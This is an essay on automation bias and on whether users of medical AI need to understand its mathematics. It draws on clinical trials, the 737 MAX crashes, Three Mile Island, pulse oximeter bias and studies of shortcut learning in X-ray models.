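If people misread explanations because they know too little about AI, training should help. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to phrase requests to them and how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily.

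Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, but only for half of the doctors. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

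Doctors who received only sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent on the reasoning score, and those who received some faulty ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The adjusted difference was larger for the doctors' first choice of diagnosis, at 18.3 points. Because only three of the six cases contained planted errors, these averages understate the effect of faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the faulty advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points per case.

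Using the AI's advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, says that the planted errors were subtle but that trained doctors should be able to identify them. The doctors could therefore have caught the errors using their medical knowledge.

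The trial compared doctors given bad AI advice with doctors given good AI advice. It had no group without AI, although a later seminar summary, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), describes the 14 points as a drop relative to unassisted doctors. The trial also had no group without training, so it can't show whether the course reduced the loss. It shows only that the course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice.

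This counts against practical training at least as much as against theory. To enter the trial, doctors needed hands-on practice in writing requests and evaluating the answers, which is close to what people recommend as a substitute for the mathematics. The course apparently did not give them a record of where this model errs in diagnosis.

Some medical students did worse with AI even after a lecture on its abilities and limits. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave the lecture to second-year students and then had 185 of them rank possible diagnoses for a patient, first alone and then with a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved, those of 26 got worse, and the other 94 scored the same as before. Students whose answers had changed said that AI had influenced them more, but their ratings of its influence were similar whether their answers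 had improved or got worse. They noticed the influence but could not tell whether it was helping them. The study had no comparison group that missed the lecture, and it used only one case.

### A workshop and a traffic light

Instruction did seem to help in a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text, why they make mistakes and how to judge their answers. For practice, the pupils predicted whether a request would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot.

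Every problem came with a suggested request. Half of these requests lacked information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce poor answers, but nobody told the pupils this. The final sample had 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not.

| | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested request when it was good | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used it when it was poor | 51.5% | 66.7% |
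| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor one | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop also told good answers from bad ones more accurately, and their final solutions were modestly better. The workshop reduced their use of both good and poor suggested requests, and the extra drop for poor ones was small enough to be due to chance, so part of the effect may have been a general reluctance to accept suggestions.

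The researchers assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, to the workshop, so the classes may have differed from the start. They left out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. Because the workshop combined an explanation of language models with practice in questioning them, it is unclear which part worked. The measures resemble the practice much more than the explanation.

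Qazi's group later tried a different remedy that required no further knowledge of AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models, each from a different developer, produced the rating. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

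So information about the reliability of an individual answer helped doctors whose general training had not been enough. The trial did not test the two parts separately, but the traffic light seems the more likely cause, because only it showed the doctors which recommendations to doubt. The light may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same mistakes. With ordinary errors, several models may go wrong on the same difficult patient, as the independently written programs did in the experiment with 27 versions, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

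Other measures also intervene when people are making a decision. Researchers have asked people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which helped in the third apartment experiment, or have delayed the AI's answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a finding that people follow wrong answers less often when the AI's text includes expressions of doubt, although the effect depends on the wording.

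### People who already know more about AI

Courses of two or 20 hours may be too short to show a benefit, so another approach is to compare people who already differ in what they know. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with the help of AI. They scored about three points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

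Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that participants with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be very technical and may not help people work with AI productively.

That is possible, but a correlation does not show that the knowledge caused the overconfidence. People who use AI often may both pick up technical knowledge and get used to accepting its answers. The researchers also did not measure overreliance directly. Someone who thinks she solved 17 problems when she solved 13 has less reason to check her work, but she may still reject a wrong answer when she sees one.

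AI literacy also covers much besides equations, and people's answers to questions about it may not predict what they do. In the French school, neither the pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI nor their answers about how they monitor their own thinking reliably predicted their behaviour or results. Someone with a high AI literacy score may not be able to derive the procedure for adjusting a network's weights, so overconfidence among high scorers is weak evidence about people who know the mathematics.

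Advocates of teaching users how AI works also have more than equations in mind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people what a system can do, how it works and where its limits lie. Its example of a useful correction is that a language model's explanation of its own answer may not reflect how the model produced that answer. It also proposes simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform, in effect a plain-language record of its errors, because few people know what a score of 85 per cent on a standard test means for their own use.

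### Errors that the mathematics could reveal

Whether mathematical knowledge can help depends first on the error. Users cannot tell from a language model's equations which of six diagnoses is wrong, or from knowing how a writing assistant works which sentence contains a mistake. It would be unsurprising if an experiment with such diagnoses found no benefit from mathematical knowledge, and that result would be little evidence about other tasks.

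The inflated price of the apartment with three bathrooms is different, because a person can derive it from the formula. Other errors fall in between, such as that of the model with two inputs that always occurred together. A user can't prove such an error from the mathematics, but can use it to suspect the error and decide which test to run. A fair experiment would include all these kinds of error, so that its result did not depend on which kind was chosen.

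The experiment would also have to teach mathematics and vary nothing else. Radiologists could take one of two courses of equal length. One would teach the model's equations, with exercises in reasoning from them. The other would cover the model's training data and error record, with practice on its past mistakes. A third group would take neither course. All three groups would then read the same films with the same model. If the first group did better than the third but worse than the second, the mathematics would have some value, but a hospital with 20 hours for training should use them for the second course.

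Technical knowledge protects users from a program's errors only if it leads them to reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting many more of the right ones, so a study has to count both. Suppose a program reads 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, and a course makes doctors override a fifth of its outputs at random. They will then reject about 2 of the 10 wrong outputs, but also about 18 of the 90 right ones.

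Such an experiment needs far more people than most of these studies had. In its advance registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), Qazi's team planned for 25 doctors in each group and expected this to be enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of doctors needed, so a benefit of 4 points would take about 100 in each group, and a benefit of 2 points about 400. With 22 doctors in each group, a modest benefit from mathematics could easily go unnoticed.

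The most persuasive evidence that mathematical knowledge protects users would come from errors that nobody had yet recorded. Users can learn known errors from a list, which may protect them as well as the mathematics would. But suppose the hospital installs a new scanner, and the program starts to fail in a way that appears in no manual. If doctors who had studied the equations noticed this sooner than other doctors, or predicted which films would be affected, and could still do so a year after the course, practice and a list of known errors could not easily replace what they had learned.

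## Medicines, aircraft, reactors and pulse oximeters compared

Until someone runs such an experiment, the history of other tools is probably the best guide to whether people can safely use something they do not understand. Doctors prescribe drugs whose action nobody can fully explain, and pilots and reactor operators control machines that no single person fully understands. The useful questions about each tool are what its users did not know, what they relied on instead, what went wrong, and what knowledge would have prevented it.

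*Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) reports interviews with 59 intensive care staff in 24 countries, conducted in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Some wanted AI to explain its conclusions. Most cared more about evidence that it was helpful and safe, and they pointed out that they already used equipment they did not understand. One doctor had little idea how a dialysis machine works but was reassured by its safety record and by the continuous monitoring of it. An anaesthetist was used to monitors with secret algorithms, and wanted above all to know when they could be wrong. Hardly any of them had used AI at work, so they were mostly describing what they expected of it.

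### Aspirin and lithium

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicines to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for decades before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation. Doctors have used lithium to steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder since 1949, and how it works is still uncertain. London concludes that opacity is not new in medicine, and that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation.

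He adds that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped early because these people developed more lung cancer than those who did not take the supplements.

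A trial can show that a drug works without a theory of how it works, because chance decides who receives it. If the groups are large and otherwise alike, the drug is the likely cause of any clear difference between them. Doctors then need to know the safe dose. For lithium they usually aim for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre of blood, and signs of poisoning often appear above 1.5, so patients have regular blood tests. In the late 1940s American shops sold lithium chloride as a salt substitute, with no dose limit and no blood tests, and several people died. Dose limits and blood tests now protect patients, whereas what doctors know today about how lithium steadies moods would not have helped those customers.

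But doctors do know how lithium leaves the body. The kidneys handle it much like sodium, so a patient who is dehydrated or takes certain diuretics retains more of it. A doctor can infer from this when to order an extra blood test, much as Kieras's participants inferred what to do from the connections in the control panel.

Trials are too small to reveal every rare harm, so doctors and regulators also rely on reports of side effects. One of aspirin's worst side effects took about 80 years to discover. Around 1980, American investigators studied children with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver that follows an infection. These children were far more likely to have taken aspirin than children who had similar infections but did not develop the syndrome. Officials warned parents, and reported American cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than two a year between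 1994 and 1997. Vane's discovery had not led anyone to expect the problem. Investigators found it by counting cases, after a great many children had already fallen ill.

London wants similar safeguards for learned models. Regulators would limit each model to tasks on which testers have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers would look for conditions in which the model fails and compare it with ordinary care in trials, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

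### The reasons a doctor owes her patient

Researchers disagree about London's argument. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

One objection is that doctors owe their patients reasons. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain their diagnoses and recommendations can't treat patients effectively or respect their dignity and autonomy. A patient who doubts a frightening diagnosis may accept it once he hears what supports it, and a patient with bad side effects is more likely to persevere if he knows why his doctor chose the treatment. Patients can also hardly choose between treatments themselves if nobody can tell them why the program recommends one of them.

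Chan therefore allows doctors to use opaque AI only when the patient is so ill that he has little to lose, or when the doctor can confirm the suggestion independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. A radiologist who sees the nodule herself at the spot qXR-Detect has marked can give the patient her own reasons. The objection is stronger against a program whose output she cannot check, such as a score for a patient's risk of dying within a year. Even then, she lacks an explanation of this patient's score, and a course in the mathematics of training would not supply one.

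*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify a decision. But if the explanation is not close enough to the truth, the clinician would be giving the patient a false reason.

Chan also thinks the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works, but she knows she chose it because her patient has unstable moods. She can also look up how old the people in the trials were and how many of them improved. If a program recommends a treatment, it may give her a probability of success but not the facts about the patient that led to the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can compare her patient with the people in the program's training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial.

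Trial data on a program, if the developers publish them, are less useful than trial data on a drug. Everyone given lithium in a trial received the same drug, but a program may recommend something different for each patient, so a trial of the program contains little evidence about any unusual recommendation. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. By the calculation for a test without failures, the rate of that harm is probably at most 0.1 per cent. Now suppose a program advises 3,000 people and recommends a rare treatment to six of them, none of whom is harmed. By the same calculation, the rate of harm from that recommendation could be as high as 39 per cent. Chan worries most about such cases, in which a program combines scraps of data to propose a treatment that nobody has tried for the patient's illness.

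Results for drugs also carry over from one place to another better than results for learned models do, according to a paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote. Its example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in a hospital in Thailand, because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this was a weakness of the model and its training data, which explaining its outputs would not have fixed. That seems right, but it also means that London's safeguards have to be stricter for learned models than for drugs, because a good trial in one hospital is weaker evidence that a model will work in another.

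### A function the pilots had not heard of

Airline pilots rely on manuals and training to learn what matters about an aircraft. For the Boeing 737 MAX, both left out a piece of software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, with larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose back down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

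MCAS could act only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down by 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. When a pilot corrected this with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still too high. The stabiliser's nose-down limit was a little under 5 degrees, so two bursts without a correction could move it from neutral to the limit.

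Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and cut the power to its motor within seconds, a procedure they already knew. Congressional investigators later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

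On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. MCAS stopped when the crew extended the flaps and started again when they retracted them, but the crew had no way of knowing that the flaps affected it. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

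The day before the crash, another crew who did not know about MCAS met the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and reached Jakarta safely. Knowing about MCAS was not enough to prevent the next crash. Boeing had told airlines about the function by March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX had a similar sensor fault. The crew cut the power, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have switched the power back on, after which MCAS acted again and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

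The Lion Air pilots needed to know that MCAS existed, that it depended on one sensor and worked only with the flaps up, and that it would keep pushing the nose down. They could have learned this in a few minutes and practised the response in a simulator. The control equations would have added nothing they could use in the cockpit. The people assessing the design needed deeper knowledge, which some of them also lacked. Boeing had raised the limit for each nose-down burst from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development, and later investigations found that FAA staff working on the approval had not known about the change.

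When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training, but most of the fix was in the software. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the reading rises too high, and never pushes the nose down so hard that a pilot can't counter it by pulling back.

### A gauge that was right until the water boiled

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania thought they understood the gauge that showed the water level in the pressurizer, a tall tank with steam above water. The tank was connected to the circuit of water that carried heat away from the reactor, and it kept the pressure high enough that this water did not boil. Because the rest of the circuit was normally full, operators used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole circuit contained.

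Early on 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down. A relief valve above the pressurizer opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators believed it had closed. The pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. Their training had warned them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure could surge, so about five minutes into the accident they cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water.

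The circuit was in fact losing water. At its normal pressure of about 150 atmospheres, water boils at about 340°C, and the water in the circuit was at a little over 300°C. As the pressure approached 90 atmospheres, it began to boil. The steam took up far more room than the water it came from, and pushed other water up into the pressurizer. If one ignores small changes in the density of the water,

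rise in the pressurizer = volume of steam in the rest of the circuit − volume of water lost

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 cubic metres of water escape and 30 cubic metres of steam form. The pressurizer then gains 10 cubic metres of water even though the circuit as a whole has lost 20. Without steam, the level falls whenever water escapes, so the gauge was a good proxy for the water in the circuit during ordinary operation, but not once steam formed. Someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak after more than two hours. About half of the reactor core melted, although little radiation escaped.

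An operator could have seen that the water was boiling by comparing the pressure with the temperature, which required no nuclear physics. Both readings were available in the control room, and a printed table gives the boiling point of water at each pressure.

Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had already recognized the problem. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor of the same make. The level rose there too, and the operators cut back the water, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. In 1978 the engineers urged their company to warn other plants, but the warning was never sent. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the manufacturer's simulator could not show the level rising while the pressure fell, so training on it could not have prepared operators for this.

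### An engineer on each shift

The commission judged that the operators' training had been too shallow to prepare them for a situation they had not practised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not turn every operator into an engineer within a few months, so it required plants to have a shift technical adviser on duty. The adviser needed a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, and instruction in how the plant behaves in accidents. Because he did not run the controls, he was free to consider whether the readings made sense together. He had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes. An adviser who took that long at Three Mile Island would have arrived too late to stop the operators from cutting back the pumps, but would have had about two hours to notice the mistake.

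The dispute over whether operators themselves should have degrees lasted ten years. In 1988 the NRC proposed requiring degrees for senior operators or, in an alternative version, only for shift supervisors. Opponents said this would block the promotion of experienced operators without degrees, and so take experience out of the control room. In August 1989 the NRC dropped the proposal and instead encouraged operators to study. In 1985 it had already allowed plants to combine the adviser's post with that of a senior operator. The NRC had decided that somebody on the shift should understand the engineering, and that the others could rely on training and experience.

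It is hard to tell how much the advisers helped, because plants also made other changes after the accident. They installed instruments that show how close the water is to boiling and whether the relief valve is actually open. They also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms without first identifying the cause. These changes gave everyone on the shift, including people who could not have derived it, the knowledge that had been missing in 1979.

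### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much of the haemoglobin in arterial blood is carrying oxygen. Nurses and doctors read the percentage and rarely think about where it comes from. The device shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than haemoglobin without it. With each heartbeat, extra arterial blood enters the finger and the light that gets through dims slightly. The device divides this pulsing part by the steady part for each colour, and compares the two results:

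R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

It then converts R into a percentage. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.4 means 100 per cent and an R of 1 means 85 per cent. Manufacturers calibrate the conversion by having volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, comparing R with measurements of the oxygen in their blood, and fitting a curve to the results. The conversion is therefore fitted to data, much like a very small learned model, and depends on whose data the makers used.

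In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests done within ten minutes. They counted how often the blood test showed an oxygen saturation below 88 per cent, which is dangerously low, when the oximeter read 92 to 96 per cent, which doctors often consider acceptable.

| Blood oxygen below 88% although the oximeter showed 92–96% | Black patients | White patients |
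|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan hospital, 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care units in 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

In both sets of records, the oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. These patients were not a random sample, because doctors had ordered the blood tests for their own reasons, and race is only a rough substitute for skin colour. The FDA has since acknowledged differences in accuracy between people with lighter and darker skin.

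The physics gave reason to expect errors, because melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared. The formula for R seems to cancel this effect because pigment does not pulse. If pigment halves the red light, it halves both the pulsing part and the steady part, and R stays the same. The cancellation is exact only if each light has a single wavelength and travels through the finger by a simple path. Real lamps emit a band of wavelengths, pigment filters some of them more than others, and tissue scatters the light. Someone who knew only the formula could have concluded that skin colour makes no difference, but knowing its assumptions would have given them a reason to test.

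Researchers had in fact found the problem long before. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues date the first reports to nearly 40 years ago. The tests for approval did not reveal it because they used few people and averaged over them. The FDA's advice from 2013 suggested at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15 per cent if that was more, should have dark skin. The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean square error. Testers square each error, average the squares and take the root, and a result of up to 3 percentage points is generally acceptable. Suppose eight volunteers with light skin have errors of 1.5 points and two with dark skin have errors of 5 points. The result is

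√((8 × 1.5² + 2 × 5²) / 10) ≈ 2.6

and the device passes. Squaring also removes the sign, so the measure treats a reading that is too high the same as one that is too low, although only a reading that is too high hides a lack of oxygen.

The FDA has still not finalized its new guidance for pulse oximeter manufacturers. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (FDA, 2025) is a draft marked as not for implementation. Healthcare Dive reports that the draft recommends at least 150 participants in three groups, and that the FDA plans to list online the oximeters labelled as working equally well across groups. Even the final version will not be binding, since manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal year 2027.

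The draft doesn't cover oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of those in pharmacies. According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the FDA may also treat wearables that estimate oxygen saturation as wellness products under a policy it revised in January 2026, if their makers have validated the readings and relate them to something like sleep or exercise. Some manufacturers already test their medical devices on different skin tones. Philips (2026) announced a newly cleared sensor with an error of 1.6 points and a difference of less than half a point between the light-skinned and dark-skinned groups, though these are the company's own figures.

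To use a pulse oximeter more safely, a nurse needs to know that it can read too high in patients with dark skin and that a blood test can settle a doubtful case. She doesn't need to understand the optics. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* similarly advises people at home to watch their symptoms and not rely on the device alone.

### What a learned model has in common with these tools

A few sentences would have supplied the knowledge missing in the Lion Air cockpit, at Three Mile Island and beside the oximeter, but those sentences are easy to pick out only in hindsight. A reactor operator could have memorised hundreds of them without learning the one about boiling water. Someone who understood why the water level normally follows the amount of water could have worked it out when needed. This is the best argument for having such a person available, even if most users never need the theory.

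Users of drugs, aircraft and reactors don't need to know the theory because they have other protections. These tools behave consistently, their limits are known, people report their failures, and crews can rehearse emergencies. Usually somebody also understands how they work internally. A learned model can have some of these protections, but not all of them to the same degree.

The makers of a learned model can keep the model itself unchanged. Copies of a program with frozen weights are more alike than pills from two factories, and a hospital can treat each retrained version as a new product. But the model's accuracy depends on patients, scanners and lighting, which the makers cannot keep constant. Patients' kidneys handle lithium in much the same way in Thailand as in Michigan, but there is no comparable guarantee that an image model will work equally well in both places.

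Limits are harder to set for a model than for a drug. If lithium is safe at 0.6 and at 1.0 millimoles per litre, a doctor can reasonably assume it is safe at 0.8. With a program that reads chest X-rays, no single number measures how far a new X-ray is from those on which the program is reliable, and one that looks to her like it falls between two others may get a quite different score. Developers can list the approved uses and make the program reject X-rays that fall outside them, as with ChestView US, but this covers only the differences they have thought of.

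Failure reporting could work better for models than for drugs in one respect. A hospital can keep the film and the version number and rerun the program to reproduce the error exactly, which nobody can do with a side effect. But a model's errors are easy to overlook. Reye's syndrome stood out because it is unusual, while a nodule the program missed looks like any other missed nodule. Reports are also of little use unless someone has to act on them. Engineers knew about Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, and researchers had described the fault in oximeters decades before Sjoding's study. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

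Emergencies are easy to stage for a program that reads X-rays, but a folder of misread films can leave out the failure that matters, as the Babcock & Wilcox simulator did.

These technologies differ most in whether anyone understands their inner workings. Boeing's engineers could trace the crashes to a single sensor, change the logic and explain why the new version would behave differently. The developers of a large network can retrain and retest it, but they usually cannot trace an error to its cause in the weights. Doctors can use lithium safely enough without anyone having that kind of understanding, because it acts in much the same way everywhere and they can measure its level in the blood. Airliners and large learned models both meet widely varying conditions, but engineers can calculate how an airliner will respond and cannot yet do so for a large model.

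## Where testing and practice fail for learned models

Users of a large network have to rely on tests and experience. Both can mislead them, even if the testers did their work well and the program has not changed.

### A different mix of patients

Suppose a program misreads 1 per cent of films from ordinary patients and 20 per cent of films from intensive care, where tubes and wires lie across the chest. In a hospital where 5 per cent of films come from intensive care, its overall error rate is

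0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

Then a neighbouring hospital closes its intensive care unit and sends its patients over, and the share rises to 40 per cent. The error rate becomes

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%

A program's error rate in use is the average of its error rates on each type of case, weighted by each type's share of the cases.

The original test was accurate for the original patients. Practice misleads in the same way. Radiologists who saw about two errors in every 100 films learned to trust the program accordingly, and they now see more than four times as many. If the department had recorded a separate error rate for each type of patient, whoever manages the program could have worked out the 8.6 per cent error rate before the first new patient arrived and warned the radiologists. The radiologists would need only that warning, though they may be the first to notice that the patients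 have changed.

Someone has to ask for a record of how often a model is wrong. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from an American non-profit, describes how the British government used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English test for foreigners. Officials did not understand how often the program was wrong, and poorly trained staff checked the recordings it flagged. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people by mistake.

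The calculation can't be completed if the test left out a type of patient. If 5 per cent of films came from children, on whom nobody had tested the program, and it still misread 1.95 per cent of the other films, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.9 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the error rate for each type of patient stays the same, but a new scanner may change those rates.

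The mix of cases can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the hospital. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a celebrity falling ill with a rare disease, which leads many more people to ask their doctors about it. A different mix can also raise a model's score. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a model whose AUC was 5 to 11 per cent higher on outside films than on films from its own source. The researchers concluded that the outside set contained more films on which human readers agreed, and those are probably easier to classify. A good result on one outside set is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well everywhere.

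### Networks that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

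Much of the network's higher AUC came from a difference in how common pneumonia was in the two hospitals' films. More than nine in ten of the films with pneumonia were from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others were from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH film, without examining the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. Those two figures would have been more useful to a radiologist, who usually works in one hospital.

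Zech and colleagues trained another network just to tell where a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the films from both places. The metal markers that technicians put in the corner of the image to show left and right were a strong clue. Covering them would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH film were enough on their own to identify it.

This showed that a network could recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia networks did so. To find out, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5 per cent of all patients had pneumonia, and varied only how many of the cases came from each hospital.

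| Pneumonia in the training films | AUC on new films from the same two hospitals | AUC on films from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more accurately pneumonia could be predicted from which hospital a film came from, the better the networks did on films from the same hospitals, but they did no better on films from Indiana. Only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the gap between the columns in the two lower rows is much too large to be chance.

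Testing on held-back films could not expose this shortcut, because it worked on them too. A doctor at Mount Sinai would have found the program less accurate than advertised without learning why. A list of the training films' sources, with the number of pneumonia cases from each, would have been enough to make someone suspect the shortcut. Whoever designs the test needs that list, since a radiologist can't rebalance the training data.

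Training and testing a model at one hospital does not remove the danger. A network could also distinguish between films taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department and films taken on its wards, with no mistakes in more than 6,000 films. The emergency department and the wards used portable machines from different makers, and the hospital stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

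Some shortcuts even survive tests at other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that had learned to find tubes could do well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss a collapsed lung in a new patient who has no tube yet. Testers can catch this by using only X-rays taken before treatment, but to think of doing so they have to know how doctors treat a collapsed lung. One radiologist on the test team could supply that knowledge for everyone who later uses the program.

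### The wrong target

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so among patients with the same predicted cost, the Black patients were sicker.

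Suppose two people have equally bad heart failure. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, rarely sees a doctor and costs $5,000. If a program that ranks patients for extra care by predicted cost got both sums right to the dollar, testers who compared its predictions with the bills would find no errors, but it would still rank the second patient far below the first. A nurse who runs the extra-care programme wouldn't notice the problem either, because the patients she meets really are ill and she never meets the ones the program passed over.

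She could have suspected the problem just from knowing that the score predicts cost. The training mathematics would not have helped, because the equations are the same whether the target is cost or illness. But she can't change the target, so it is more important that the developers and the hospital managers who buy the program know what it predicts. To find out how much harm a proxy target does, somebody also needs a separate measure of what people care about, in this case illness.

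### Equal scores, different models

Even with sound data and a sensible target, a test score may not determine how a model will behave. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to find eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. They did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers compared two of the networks closely and found that a given risk score meant nearly the same thing in both for the four familiar cameras, but not for the new one.

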